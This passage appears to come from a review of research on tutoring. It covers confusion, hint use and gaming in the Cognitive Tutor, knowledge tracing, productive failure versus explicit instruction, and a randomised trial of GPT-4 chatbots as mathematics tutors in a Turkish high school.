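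D'Mello and colleagues tested this idea in two experiments, reported in *Confusion can be beneficial for learning* (2014). Students took part in three-way conversations about scientific reasoning. The other two speakers sometimes endorsed incorrect or contradictory claims, as South Carolina Public Radio's *Sometimes Confusion Is a Good Thing* (2015) explains. The researchers inferred confusion from inconsistent answers to the questions that followed, so students did not have to recognize or admit it. Students confused by the contradictions did better on a final test of the main ideas.

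The theory behind the experiments holds that confusion helps only if it is "appropriately induced, regulated, and resolved". Lehman (2014), in *Interventions to Regulate Confusion during Learning*, adds that students learn through the reflection and problem solving they do while resolving confusion, and that they cannot always resolve it alone. A tutor that moves on without correcting a false claim may have taught the student something false. If the student can't settle the disagreement about the truck, the tutor has to help them settle it before the conversation ends.

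The evidence that confusion itself causes learning is weaker than the test results suggest. Researchers can decide which students hear a contradiction, but not which of them become confused. Students who notice that two speakers disagree may already be paying closer attention, which could explain their better scores. South Carolina Public Radio similarly raises the possibility that confusion only marks some other useful mental process. The same doubt applies to another study it describes, in which students who spent more of a lesson confused learned more and bored students learned less.

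### What language models change

People had to write the expected points, misconceptions, hints and prompts for every AutoTutor problem. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (Vanacore, Closser and colleagues, 2026) describes such systems as expensive to author and limited in conversation. A language model can draft this material and recognize that "they push just as hard as each other" means the forces are equal.

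Material written by a model still needs checking. Vanacore and colleagues cite a study in which experts discarded between 25% and 47% of GPT-3.5's hints, depending on the topic. In another study, GPT-4 checked its own hints and rejected 14%, and human reviewers found no further errors. Both models are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current models' hints.

OpenTutor, a direct descendant of the method, teaches narrow topics such as how to assess suicide risk. It uses a language model to grade short answers on several concepts at once, and the grades determine how it guides the student towards a correct answer. OpenTutor keeps AutoTutor's list of expected points but replaces the word matching, which worked poorly on short replies.

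Vanacore and colleagues observe that many other conversational tutors depend largely on a language model's default behaviour and well-written instructions. They recommend keeping two methods from older systems: detecting students' emotions, and knowledge tracing, which maintains a running estimate of the skills each student has mastered. A tutor with this estimate could treat "equal?" differently depending on whether the student had explained equal forces the day before or had only ever answered prompts about them.

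These are design proposals, and Vanacore and colleagues found very few thorough studies of whether the new tutors improve learning. They also cite evidence that models with top marks on teaching exams have trouble interpreting real educational dialogue, so a high exam score does not show that a model will notice a student's confusion. The physics experiments suggest a demanding trial that would compare the tutor with a clear written explanation of the same points and include students who find that explanation too hard to follow alone.

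## What a geometry tutor learned about students who avoid or misuse help

AutoTutor's students rarely asked questions, even when the program invited them to, but they would have had to put their questions into words. In the Cognitive Tutor, a family of mathematics programs from Carnegie Mellon University, students can click a button for a hint about the current step. The geometry version, used in hundreds of American schools, recorded every click, so researchers could check whether students would ask for help when they didn't have to phrase a question. Many still didn't ask, and many others clicked through the hints until they reached the answer.

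### How the tutor follows a student

The Cognitive Tutor checks each step of a problem as the student enters it. It has a set of correct and faulty rules for solving problems, and it searches for one that would produce the student's entry. Researchers call this model tracing.

Suppose a student has to find the top angle of an isosceles triangle whose base angles are each 50°. The correct rules give 180 − 50 − 50 = 80. A student who forgets the second base angle enters 130. If the tutor has a faulty rule for that mistake, it can point out the missing angle at once. If the student enters 75 and no rule produces it, the tutor can only mark it wrong. Like BUGGY, the tutor can recognize only errors that someone has already described, but it doesn't need a whole test to do so.

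To decide which problems to set next, the tutor uses knowledge tracing, its running estimate of the skills a student has mastered. The method treats a skill as either known or unknown, and allows for students who slip on a skill they know or guess correctly on one they don't. After a wrong answer, Bayes' rule gives:

P(known | wrong) = P(known) × slip ÷ [P(known) × slip + (1 − P(known)) × (1 − guess)]

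With a starting estimate of 0.40, a slip rate of 0.10 and a guess rate of 0.20, the new estimate is 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.48), or about 0.08. The tutor then allows for the chance that the student learned the skill while working on the step. With a learning rate of 0.10, the estimate rises to 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.10, or about 0.17.

| Student's answers, in order | Estimate after the answer | Estimate after allowing for learning |
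|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Correct | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Correct | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Correct | 0.96 | 0.97 |

If the tutor requires 0.95 for mastery, this student reaches it with the third correct answer. The calculation doesn't account for the reason for the error, so a slip and a misconception lower the estimate equally.

The tutor counts only the student's first action on each step, and it treats a request for a hint the same as a wrong answer. Koedinger, Aleven and colleagues point out in *In vivo experiments on whether supporting metacognition in intelligent tutoring systems yields robust learning* that this may tempt students to guess. In the example, a student who starts at 0.40 and asks for a hint drops to 0.17. One who guesses also drops to 0.17 if the guess is wrong, but rises to 0.78 if it is right. After a wrong guess, the student can still ask for a hint without dropping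 further.

In *Towards Tutoring Metacognition*, Roll, Aleven and colleagues list "Making an error is better than asking for a hint" among students' faulty beliefs. Acting on that belief may be a bad way to learn geometry, but this scoring penalizes an error no more than a hint request, and an attempt might succeed. The tutor could ignore hint requests when estimating a student's skill, but it would lose a useful sign that the student doesn't know the skill.

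### What students did with the hint button

The tutor gave hints in a sequence. The early ones explained the idea behind the step, and after the last, called the bottom-out hint, the student only had to type in the answer. Students could also look up about 25 theorems in a glossary.

Aleven and Koedinger found in 2000 that after several consecutive errors on a step, students were more likely to try again than to ask for a hint. Trying again makes sense after one slip, but after several it looks much more like help avoidance. Several wrong entries with no hint request are also better evidence of trouble than a student's answer to "Do you understand?", and the tutor can act on them without waiting for the student to ask for help.

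Koedinger and colleagues report that when students did ask for hints, they went on to the final (bottom-out) hint 82% of the time. Students rarely opened the glossary.

Estimates of help abuse depend on how researchers count it. According to LearnLab's *Help abuse*, Aleven and others found in 2006 that students abused hints on 36% of their actions, but on only 14% if a run of rapid requests counted as one action. A student who quickly clicks five times to reach the last hint makes five abusive requests by the first method and one by the second.

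The researchers also wrote a model of good help-seeking, and used model tracing to compare students' behaviour with it. In this model, students should take time over problems and hints, and ask for help when a step is unfamiliar or when they can't see how to fix an error. The less familiar the step, the more specific the help should be, so a student with some knowledge might use the glossary while a beginner asks for a hint.

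Razzaq and Heffernan, in *Hints*, cite a 2004 analysis by Aleven and others in which 72% of students' actions counted as unproductive help-seeking. In a later classroom experiment, the researchers' model of help-seeking classed only 17% of actions as errors. Students had not necessarily improved that much, because the researchers had also changed the model. Its first version told everyone to slow down, but they found that quick attempts on familiar steps were associated with large learning gains, so they revised the model to permit them.

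In that later experiment, students who made more help-seeking errors improved less in geometry (a correlation of −0.42). This could mean that misusing help harms learning, or that students with little interest in geometry both misuse help and learn less. Even after years of this work, Roll, Baker and colleagues wrote in *On the Benefits of Seeking (and Avoiding) Help in Online Problem-Solving Environments* that it was still not entirely clear which help-seeking strategies are desirable.

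### Coaching students to ask for help

If misusing help harms learning, students who learn to use help well should learn more geometry. The researchers tested this with the Help Tutor, an addition to the geometry program that commented on how students used help. It might suggest a hint to a struggling student or tell one who was rushing to slow down.

*Improving students' help-seeking skills using metacognitive feedback in an intelligent tutoring system* (Roll, Aleven and colleagues, 2011) describes two experiments. The first, with 58 students, compared the ordinary program with one that included the Help Tutor. The second, with 67 students, added a classroom lesson on seeking help, along with exercises in which students judged their own ability.

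| What the researchers measured | Effect of the coaching |
|---|---|
| Use of help during the coaching | Better on several measures, including fewer bottom-out hints and more time reading hints |
| Use of help in the following month, without coaching (second experiment) | Still better, mainly in time spent reading hints |
| Answers about what to do in imagined situations | Better in the second experiment only |
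| Use of optional hints on a paper test | No difference |
| Geometry | No difference in either experiment |

The coaching had a lasting effect on how students used the program. In the month after it ended, coached students spent 12 seconds reading a hint before asking for the next one, compared with 8 seconds for the others. But both groups learned about the same amount of geometry. Roll and colleagues call the test scores a "virtual tie", so it seems unlikely that the coaching had a useful benefit that the experiments were too small to detect.

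Koedinger and colleagues suggest that students may have read the hints for longer without thinking harder about them. Motivation may also have mattered. In interviews, students often agreed with the Help Tutor's comments but disliked receiving them. Students were used to ignoring the early hints, and the researchers suspect they treated the Help Tutor's advice the same way. Coached students were no better at choosing what to do first on a new step, before the Help Tutor had commented, which suggests they were mostly following instructions.

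An earlier experiment with the geometry program had better results. One group had to name the theorem behind each step, while the other only solved the problems. Both spent the same amount of time, so the first group practised only about half as many solution steps. The first group still did as well on ordinary problems, and did better at recognizing when a problem gave too little information to solve.

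Students had to give these explanations to finish a problem, but they could ignore the Help Tutor and still finish. The two programs also differed in other ways, so the comparison only suggests that an unrequested message is better used to get the student thinking about the angle than to comment on how they use the hint button.

### Gaming the system

Ryan Baker and others studied students who "game the system", which means trying to get through the program "by exploiting properties of the system rather than by learning the material". Gaming includes clicking rapidly through hints, which is a form of help abuse, and entering 1, 2, 3 and so on until the tutor accepts a number. Baker and others found in 2004 that students who gamed learned less. There is some evidence that gaming does more harm on steps students don't know than on steps they already know.

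The researchers built a detector for the harmful kind of gaming and connected it to a cartoon character called Scooter. Scooter looked increasingly displeased while a student was gaming. If the student got an answer that way, Scooter gave them extra exercises on the material they had skipped. The researchers compared 51 middle-school students who used Scooter in a lesson on scatterplots with 51 who took the lesson without it.

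Observers saw 18% of students gaming the system when Scooter was present and 33% when it was absent, a marginally significant difference. Students who gamed did so about as often in both groups, and the groups showed no overall difference in learning.

The extra exercises looked more promising. The third of students who received the most exercises started behind their classmates and had caught up by the final test. Without Scooter, students who often gamed harmfully started behind and fell further back. But the researchers did not assign the exercises at random, so other differences between the students may explain the result. Scooter's angry expressions had no apparent connection with learning, and students who received its interventions generally disliked Scooter.

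Gaming depends more on the lesson than on the student. In a year of middle-school data, differences between lessons accounted for 55% of the variation in harmful gaming, while stable differences between students accounted for at most 16%. In two other studies, bored students were about twice as likely as others to start gaming within the next three minutes. Two studies that looked for a link between gaming and anxiety found none.

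A student who enters 1, 2, 3 may therefore be reacting to a dull or badly designed lesson. The tutor can respond without being asked, but there is more evidence for a short exercise on the skipped idea than for a reprimand.

### When the answer works as an example

Some students who click straight to the last hint may be using it sensibly. In *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples*, Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008) argue that this last, or "bottom-out", hint can serve as a worked example, a solved problem that a student studies to learn the method. A student who sees that an angle is 80° and works out why has learned something, even if they skipped the explanation.

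The program could not record students' thoughts, so Shih and colleagues estimated from its timings how long students thought about these hints:

thinking time = (time from hint to answer − typing time) + (time on next step − usual time on next step)

The second part allows for students who enter the answer first and think about it afterwards. The "usual time" is based on steps that followed a step the student had solved without a bottom-out hint. Suppose a student typically takes 9 seconds to enter the answer, including 1 second to type it, and then spends 14 seconds on the next step instead of the usual 11. The estimate is (9 − 1) + (14 − 11) = 11 seconds. Shih and colleagues used medians because the longest recorded pause was over 25 minutes and would have distorted an average.

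They applied this to data from the theorem-naming experiment. Among 18 students who only solved problems, those who spent more time thinking tended to have larger learning gains (a correlation of 0.48). Total time spent on the program was a weaker predictor (0.23). Among 19 students who also named theorems, the correlation between thinking time and learning was 0.41.

These groups are small, and nobody instructed some students to think longer than others, so the results may partly reflect how diligent the students were. Students who thought longer may also have known more at the start. Thinking time was unrelated to scores on the initial test, but those scores bunched near the bottom, so the test could not distinguish well between students who knew a little and those who knew nothing.

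The finding weakens the case for treating every quick route to the answer as help abuse. A tutor could show the answer and then ask which theorem explains it, or set another triangle problem. It could do the same when it offers the solution unasked, since students still need to do something with it. But asking for a theorem doesn't guarantee more thought. Students who had to name theorems did not, on average, think longer about bottom-out hints, which give the answer, as they went on.

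### Practising without ever reaching mastery

Knowledge tracing can keep a student practising a skill indefinitely. With the numbers used earlier, the estimate for a student who alternates between wrong and correct answers is only 0.66 after ten attempts, and it never passes 0.7 however long the pattern continues. A tutor that requires 0.95 will therefore keep setting problems.

Beck and Gong (2013), in *Wheel-Spinning*, compare such students to a car stuck in mud. They count a student as wheel-spinning on a skill after ten practice opportunities without mastery. By that measure, students were wheel-spinning in about 31% of the student-skill pairs from an algebra version of the Cognitive Tutor and in 38% of those from ASSISTments, a free online program for practising school mathematics. The limit of ten is somewhat arbitrary, and some of these students might have succeeded on the eleventh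 or twelfth attempt.

*Understanding Wheel Spinning in the Context of Affective Factors* (Rodrigo and Beck, 2014) examined 116 students in the Philippines who used the scatterplot lesson. The analysis suggests that confusion, but not boredom, causes wheel-spinning. Wheel-spinning in turn seems to lead to gaming, so a student may start clicking through hints after honest attempts have failed. The study was observational, so the direction of cause is uncertain. Scooter had no detectable effect on wheel-spinning.

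Wheel-spinning gives a tutor a strong reason to offer proactive help, meaning help the student hasn't asked for. The student has already had ten chances to learn from the usual problems and hints, and an eleventh similar problem is unlikely to be enough. The tutor could go back to an earlier skill, work through a solution or alert the teacher. The tutor may not have to wait for ten attempts, since later research found that data from the first three can help distinguish students who will stay stuck from those who will eventually succeed.

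### Hints that nobody asked for

If students don't ask for help when they need it, the simplest remedy is to show a hint after every error. Razzaq and Heffernan tested this in ASSISTments with 72 eighth graders. Each student practised one algebra topic with a hint button and another with automatic hints after each error. The researchers randomly assigned students to different orders of topics and types of help.

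Among the 61 students who completed both parts, scores rose by 14 percentage points with the button and 4 points with automatic hints. On a four-problem test, those gains equal about half a problem and a sixth of a problem. The button's advantage was 0.35 SD, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.74.

Getting hints on request rather than automatically mainly helped students who asked for many hints. Those who asked for few did about equally well either way. Razzaq and Heffernan suggest that frequent users may have known when a hint would be most useful and found the automatic ones distracting. Some of the other students may have been avoiding help, and automatic hints may have made up for their reluctance to ask, but the experiment cannot confirm this.

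The students were used to the button and had only one class period to adapt to automatic hints. They also took the final test immediately, so the experiment didn't measure what they remembered later. More importantly, giving an automatic hint after every error treats a slip like an impasse. The result is evidence against that rule, but weaker evidence about a tutor that waits for several errors on the same step. Razzaq and Heffernan cite a 2006 study by Murray and VanLehn that found proactive help more effective for some students.

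Waiting can also give students a chance to notice an error themselves. Koedinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which temporary workers learned to write spreadsheet formulas. One tutor responded as soon as a learner entered a faulty formula. The other let the learner copy the formula into more cells and see the result, such as pay of $6,000 instead of $300, and then helped them work out what had gone wrong.

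Learners with the second tutor scored 74% on a delayed test of new kinds of problem, compared with 60% for those with the first. The tutors differed in their hints as well as their timing, and Koedinger and colleagues doubt that delay alone would have helped. The error was also easy to notice, whereas a student who enters 130° for the top angle of the triangle may see nothing odd about it. A tutor that waits may therefore first have to ask what the three angles add up to.

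## Experiments on letting students struggle before explaining

Learners in the spreadsheet experiment did better when the tutor let them see a wage of $6,000 before it stepped in. That result doesn't show how long a tutor should wait when a student is stuck on something else. In 2007, Ken Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who studied such choices in the Cognitive Tutor, described the assistance dilemma as how to balance giving information and withholding it.

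LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* describes this as a dispute between supporters of direct instruction, in which a teacher explains a method before students use it, and supporters of discovery. It proposes that researchers define the kinds of help a tutor can give, then find the best amount of each for a given goal and state of the student's knowledge, instead of trying to decide which side is right.

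### What a tutor would have to predict

Suppose a tutor can either explain something now or let the student try first and explain afterwards. A simple way to write the value of trying first is:

learning from trying first = p × S + (1 − p) × F

The tutor should wait to explain if the student would learn more on average by trying first than from an immediate explanation. The average from trying first is pS + (1 − p)F, where p is the chance that the student works it out, S is how much they learn if they do, and F is how much they learn if they fail and then hear the explanation.

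Suppose, for illustration, that an immediate explanation is worth 6 marks on a later test and solving the problem alone is worth 10, but the student has only a one-in-ten chance of solving it. If failing first and then hearing the explanation is worth 4 marks, trying first is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 on average, so the tutor should explain now. If failing first and then hearing the explanation is worth 7 marks, trying first is worth 7.3 on average, so the tutor should wait.

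To guide a tutor, a theory would have to predict these values for a particular student, topic and goal before the student starts, and account for the extra time. When the student will probably fail, the outcome depends almost entirely on F, the value researchers disagree about most.

### Three strikers and no formula

Manu Kapur, a learning scientist, argues that students can benefit more from failing first than from an immediate explanation. In the method he calls productive failure, students attempt a problem that needs a concept they have not been taught. They nearly always fail, and then the teacher explains the concept. *Learning from Productive Failure* (Kapur, 2015) describes an experiment with 133 ninth graders in Singapore who had not yet studied standard deviation, a measure of spread.

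Kapur and Roll (2023) print the whole task in *Productive Failure*. Three football managers want to hire the most consistent of three strikers and ask for a formula that measures consistency. The students see each striker's goals in each of 20 seasons. All three strikers average 14 goals, with a worst season of 9 and a best of 19, so neither the average nor the range distinguishes them. The table applies three other measures to the published figures.

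| Striker | Yearly changes added up, with plus and minus signs | Average size of a yearly change | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arwen | 0 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| Backhand | 2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Right | 5 | 4.8 | 3.4 |

Arwen's yearly changes add up to zero because he starts and finishes on 14 goals, so adding them makes him look perfectly consistent even though his total moved by four or five goals every year. Ignoring whether each change is a rise or a fall fixes this problem, but the result still depends on the order of the seasons. If Arwen had scored the same totals in ascending order, his average change would have been 0.5 instead of 4.4.

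The standard deviation avoids both problems:

standard deviation = √(sum of (goals − average)² ÷ number of seasons)

Squaring makes every difference positive, and because each season is measured from the average, the order of the seasons doesn't matter. For Arwen, the standard deviation is √(138 ÷ 20) = 2.6. A student who has already tried adding up yearly changes has a reason to care why the formula squares the differences.

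Both sets of classes spent four 50-minute periods on the topic, and Kapur kept the teacher the same across the two orders.

| Period | Struggle first | Instruction first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Groups of three try to invent a formula, with no help on the mathematics | The teacher explains the standard deviation with two worked examples, and students solve a similar problem after each |
| 2 | The groups continue | Students solve three more problems, and the teacher discusses them |
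| 3 | The teacher compares the groups' formulas, then explains the standard deviation | Groups of three solve the striker problem, and the teacher discusses it |
| 4 | Students solve three practice problems, and the teacher discusses them | Students solve the same three problems, and the teacher discusses them |

The struggle-first groups invented six solutions on average, but none of the groups found the standard deviation. On a test the next day, students were equally good at calculating and interpreting a standard deviation, whether they had struggled first or heard the explanation first.

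The struggle-first students did significantly better on questions about the concept. One question was whether a classmate's measure, the average gap between neighbouring test scores, was better than the standard deviation. The scores were in ascending order, so the gaps added up to the highest score minus the lowest, regardless of the scores in between.

They also did better on transfer, which meant applying the idea to a kind of problem the lessons had not covered. In one such problem, two students were competing for a science prize, one with 94 in physics and the other with 99 in chemistry. Over twelve years, the top scores had averaged 85 in physics and 90 in chemistry, so both students were nine marks above average. But the standard deviation was 3 in physics and 6.3 in chemistry, so the physics student was 3 standard deviations above average and the chemistry student only 1.4.

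Kapur assigned whole classes either to struggle first or to hear the explanation first, so the classes may have differed in other ways. The concept questions also favoured the struggle-first students, who had just watched their teacher critique formulas that students had invented. *Productive Failure in Learning Math* addresses the first problem with two randomised studies that showed the same pattern. Both orders produced good procedural knowledge, but struggling first produced better understanding and transfer.

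In *Classroom-based Experiments in Productive Failure*, Kapur and Bielaczyc (2011) tested whether an easier task than inventing formulas would work as well. They ran three smaller experiments at boys' schools, each with two classes, and strengthened the alternative each time.

| What the other class did | Students | Where the struggle-first class did better |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary direct instruction | 74 | Comparing sets of data, and judging flawed measures |
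| Studied and ranked seven formulas that other students had invented, then had instruction | 54 | Judging flawed measures, and adding data without changing the average or standard deviation |
| Instruction that spelled out ten important features of the standard deviation | 57 | Judging flawed measures |

In the 74-student experiment, both classes scored 8.7 out of 10 on procedure, but the struggle-first class scored 6.1 on judging flawed measures while the other class scored 3.0, a very large gap of about 1.4 SD. The other two experiments suggest that a good explanation can provide some, but not all, of the benefit of struggling. Motivation may explain part of the remaining benefit. In another comparison, Kapur found that students who had failed on their own put in more mental effort and were more curious about the correct solution than students who had studied other people's failures.

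### How well the result holds up elsewhere

In 2021, Tanmay Sinha and Kapur pooled 166 comparisons with more than 12,000 participants. As Kapur and Roll report, students who tried problems first scored 0.36 SD higher on concepts and transfer (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51). In studies that followed Kapur's design closely, the effect was 0.58 SD.

There was no such advantage for procedures. Sinha told Tech & Learning's *Study* that a student who only has to compute a standard deviation will do as well with instruction first. For second to fifth graders, and for skills not tied to one subject, the estimates leaned towards instruction first. Kapur and Roll suggest that older students are better at judging their own attempts. They add that studies of younger children tended to follow the design less closely, so age may not be the whole reason. DeCaro and Rittle-Johnson did find better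 conceptual understanding among second to fourth graders who tried unfamiliar number problems before the lesson.

Two studies tested whether hints during the struggle help students learn. Kapur compared three classes, with 109 seventh graders in total. The class that received hints and prompting questions while inventing solutions learned less than the class that invented solutions without help, and not significantly more than the class that was taught first. This is weak evidence that hints do harm, because each condition had only one class. Loibl and Rummel gave students prompts such as a counterexample to their formula. These students produced better formulas but learned no more than those without prompts. A conversational tutor is good at this kind of prompting, but it should not assume that a better attempt means more learning.

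### Getting stuck with a physics tutor

Kapur's students struggled for two lessons, whereas a student with a tutor may be stuck for only a few seconds. Kurt VanLehn's theory of impasse-driven learning, which grew out of the research on subtraction bugs, explains why even a short impasse could matter. A student who gets stuck looks for help and turns it into a new step in their procedure. They add the step at the place where they got stuck, and without the impasse they would have no obvious place to put it.

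VanLehn, Siler and colleagues (2003), in *Why Do Only Some Events Cause Learning During Human Tutoring?*, looked for this pattern in about 125 hours of physics tutoring, in which two experienced tutors taught 42 university students. They tested the students on each physics principle before and after. They then examined what had happened during tutoring whenever a principle came up that the student had missed on the first test. The results for four principles were:

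| What happened | Student learned the principle | Student did not | Share who learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student got stuck, made an error or showed doubt | 33 | 29 | 53% |
| The tutor applied the principle first | 3 | 11 | 21% |
| The student applied it correctly without any sign of doubt | 2 | 17 | 11% |

One principle was that two objects moving together can count as a single body. In the training problem, one block sat on another as both slid down a slope. Sixteen students correctly treated the blocks as one body without comment, and none of them used the principle on the final test. Six of the nine students who chose wrongly or were unsure did use it. Students had been asked for the acceleration of "the two-block system", so many of the sixteen had probably followed the wording without noticing there was a principle to learn. Their right answer misled their tutors, just as a pupil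 with the zero rule would mislead a tutor by answering 25 to 52 − 27.

Explanations seemed to help with only two of the principles, and nearly every student had reached an impasse on those two. This suggests that an explanation works only once a student is stuck. VanLehn and colleagues tested this idea by looking only at students who had reached an impasse on the other two principles, and it did not hold up. Among stuck students, two of the three who heard why the two blocks count as one body learned that principle, as did four of the six who did not hear it. These numbers are too small to rule the idea out. The evidence linking impasses to learning is much stronger than any evidence linking them to the value of explanations.

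VanLehn and colleagues suggest that a tutor should let students reach an impasse, then prompt them to find and explain the right step, and give a short explanation only if they try and fail. Students were less likely to learn an equation about motion if they heard a mathematical derivation of it. Telling students why their own version of the equation was wrong may have helped, contrary to what Sleeman and colleagues had found in algebra.

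### The case for explaining first

Kirschner, Sweller and Clark (2006), in *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work*, argue that leaving beginners to work things out makes poor use of their very limited working memory, which holds whatever a person is consciously thinking about. It has room for about seven new items, perhaps only four, and people may be able to work on just two or three at once. They lose almost all of this new information within 30 seconds unless they rehearse it. These limits don't apply to material people have already learned, because they can retrieve it from long-term memory.

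Searching for a solution fills a beginner's working memory. To solve 5(x − 2) = 15, the student has to consider whether to multiply out, divide or add, remember what each move led to, and keep the goal in mind. They may reach x = 5 by chance and still not know which move to try first on a similar equation. A worked example shows x − 2 = 3 and then x = 5, so the student can think about why dividing comes first. This is why a bottom-out hint can teach a student who stops to think about it.

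Many controlled experiments support this. Sweller and Cooper found in 1985 that algebra students learned more from studying worked examples than from solving equivalent problems, and other researchers have repeated the result with many kinds of learners and material. Klahr and Nigam studied how children learn to design fair experiments by changing one factor at a time. Far more children learned this from direct instruction than by discovery, and the few who discovered it were no better at applying it elsewhere than those who were taught it.

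Struggling can even leave students worse off. Clark reviewed about 70 studies in 1989 and described several in which weaker students with little guidance scored lower after the lesson than before it. He had also found that weaker students who chose the less guided version of a course tended to enjoy it more but learn less. So a tutor can't rely on students' preferences to decide how much to explain.

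Kirschner and colleagues accept that the advantage of worked examples shrinks as students learn more and then reverses, which is called the expertise reversal effect. A student who can already solve 5(x − 2) = 15 gains nothing from reading each step, and matching the steps to what they know takes attention. Solving problems is better practice for that student. So even strong advocates of explanation want a tutor to withhold it eventually, and the tutor has to estimate what the student knows to decide when to do so.

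### What the two sides disagree about

The two sides of this debate are partly discussing different methods. Klahr and Nigam's discovery group never received the explanation, so its poor results are evidence against leaving students to discover a concept alone. Kapur agrees with that criticism but argues for delaying the explanation. Kapur and Roll stress that the struggle works only when direct instruction follows. Experiments test this claim only if they give both groups an explanation and vary whether it comes before or after the struggle.

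Even these experiments rarely change only the order. Sweller, Kirschner and Clark (2007) insist in *Why Minimally Guided Teaching Techniques Do Not Work* that a proper experiment changes one variable at a time. In Kapur's 133-student experiment, the instruction-first classes solved more practice problems, and only the struggle-first classes saw their teacher compare students' own formulas with the standard one. The benefit could come from that comparison as much as from the struggle. Results from the class that heard all ten important features only partly resolve this uncertainty. Trials of language-model tutors in Turkey and at Harvard, published in 2025, also test withholding help, but they compare whole tutors, so they cannot isolate the effect of order either.

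The sides also define "beginner" differently. Kapur's students knew nothing about standard deviation, but they knew averages, graphs and subtraction, and had an everyday sense of what makes a striker consistent. In three schools with high, medium and low mathematics results, he found that struggling first helped at every level, and that students differed less in their ability to invent solutions than in their exam results. However, *Prior math achievement and inventive production predict learning from productive failure*, by Kapur, Saba and Roll, links learning to both earlier achievement and the solutions students invent.

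Complexity is the other point of dispute, and Kapur's tasks avoid much of the burden that worries Kirschner and colleagues. Kapur and Roll advise designers to keep calculation light, let students make progress in small steps, and choose cases that students can judge by intuition. Students have less of this support when they solve an equation. A student who makes a wrong move in 5(x − 2) = 15 may get a plausible answer and learn nothing from it until someone points out the error. Both sets of results can therefore hold for the tasks studied, so a tutor has to identify which kind of task the student is working on.

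### Having something to compare

None of these experiments required students to say what confused them. Kapur's students could not have asked why the formula squares the differences, because they had never seen the formula. Their failed attempts took the place of a question, because the teacher could show what was wrong with each one. Students who invented more solutions also scored higher on the test. This may be because more able or more interested students produced more solutions, but the result fits the idea that students learn more from an explanation when they can compare it with their own attempt.

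The student who answered 2/5 for 1/2 + 1/3 has already made an attempt. The tutor can ask how 2/5 compares with 1/2, then explain why the pieces have to be the same size before they are counted.

Another student might type "I don't get it" and leave the answer box empty. The tutor could ask for something easier, such as a drawing of a half and a third or a guess at whether the sum is more than one. If the student still produces nothing, the tutor has little reason to keep waiting, because the student has no attempt to compare with the explanation. A worked solution of 1/2 + 1/3, followed at once by 1/4 + 1/5 to try alone, would serve this student better.

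## GPT Tutor in Turkey and a physics tutor at Harvard

A worked solution helps a stuck student who then tries the next problem alone, but a student with an ordinary chatbot can ask for the next solution too. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues measured what happens when students can do this, and whether a chatbot that withholds answers serves them better. They ran their trial at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. *PNAS* published the paper in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

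### Two chatbots and a textbook

Nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11 took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic the class had already studied, the students worked through practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems, and the practice and exam scores both counted towards students' grades.

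The classes differed only in what students could use during practice. Some had just their notes and textbook. Others had GPT Base, an open chat with OpenAI's GPT-4, or GPT Tutor, which used the same model with much longer instructions. The researchers assigned whole classes to each condition, but the school had placed students in those classes at random, so this was still a randomised trial.

The researchers gave GPT Base the problem and instructed it to help the student find the solution and to follow the student's instructions carefully. Students who asked for the answer usually got one, but it was not always correct.

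For GPT Tutor, they told the model never to give the full solution. It had to ask students to show their work and describe where they were stuck before it gave any help. It could then explain a mistake or give a small hint, followed by larger ones if the student still struggled. It also had to tell students whether an answer they proposed was correct. Teachers supplied the solution to every problem and notes on likely difficulties. One problem asked for the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0, and the notes covered these situations:

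| What the student does | What the tutor should do |
|---|---|
| Has made no progress | Ask what they know about the slopes of parallel lines |
| Gives the slope of the original line as 2 | Warn that the equation is not yet in the form y = mx + c, and that the slope is 2/3 |
| Has difficulty writing the equation of a line | Ask what they need in order to write one |
| Says the answer has the form 2x − 3y + c = 0 | Confirm this, and tell them to work out c, which is 13 |

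The rule that students must describe where they are stuck before getting help could shut out those who can't say what confuses them. The first row of the table offers a way around this, because a student may be able to say something about parallel lines without knowing what to ask. The instructions didn't settle whether the rule or the approach in that row should take priority.

### Better practice, but no better exam

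Compared with having no AI, GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. On the exam, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than students who had no AI, and students who had used GPT Tutor scored about the same as those without AI. The table shows these results as average marks out of 100, adjusted for earlier grades and other differences.

| | Practice, with any help provided | Exam, without help |
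|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

The 17% drop is therefore about five marks, or 0.2 SD. The effect is modest, but it appeared within a single session. Students also scored better in practice, so a teacher who saw only their practice scores would have thought GPT Base was helping.

Students did best in practice with GPT Tutor, which refused to give answers, partly because it already had the correct solutions, while GPT Base was often wrong. When the researchers asked GPT Base "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right 51% of the time. It used a wrong method 42% of the time and made an arithmetic error 8% of the time.

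Bastani and colleagues found little sign that these errors caused the lower exam scores by teaching students wrong methods. On problems where GPT Base often chose a wrong method, students using it did worse in practice but not significantly worse on the matching exam problems. Arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as wrong methods did, although students who were following the working should have caught more of the arithmetic errors. The researchers therefore concluded that many students were copying.

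The messages fit this explanation. In the first session, students using GPT Base repeated the text of the problem in 38% of their opening messages and asked for the answer in another 29%. Students using GPT Tutor asked for the answer in only 6% and proposed an answer in 27%. By the fourth session, they proposed an answer in 24% of their opening messages and sent a stock request, "can you help me figure out how to solve this problem?", in 22%. That request is more constructive than asking for the answer, but like "I don't get it," it doesn't identify what confuses the student.

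Students misjudged how the chatbots had affected their learning. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less or done worse on the exam than students without AI. Those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better, although they hadn't. A school that relied on student surveys would probably have kept both chatbots.

### Why the hints produced no gain

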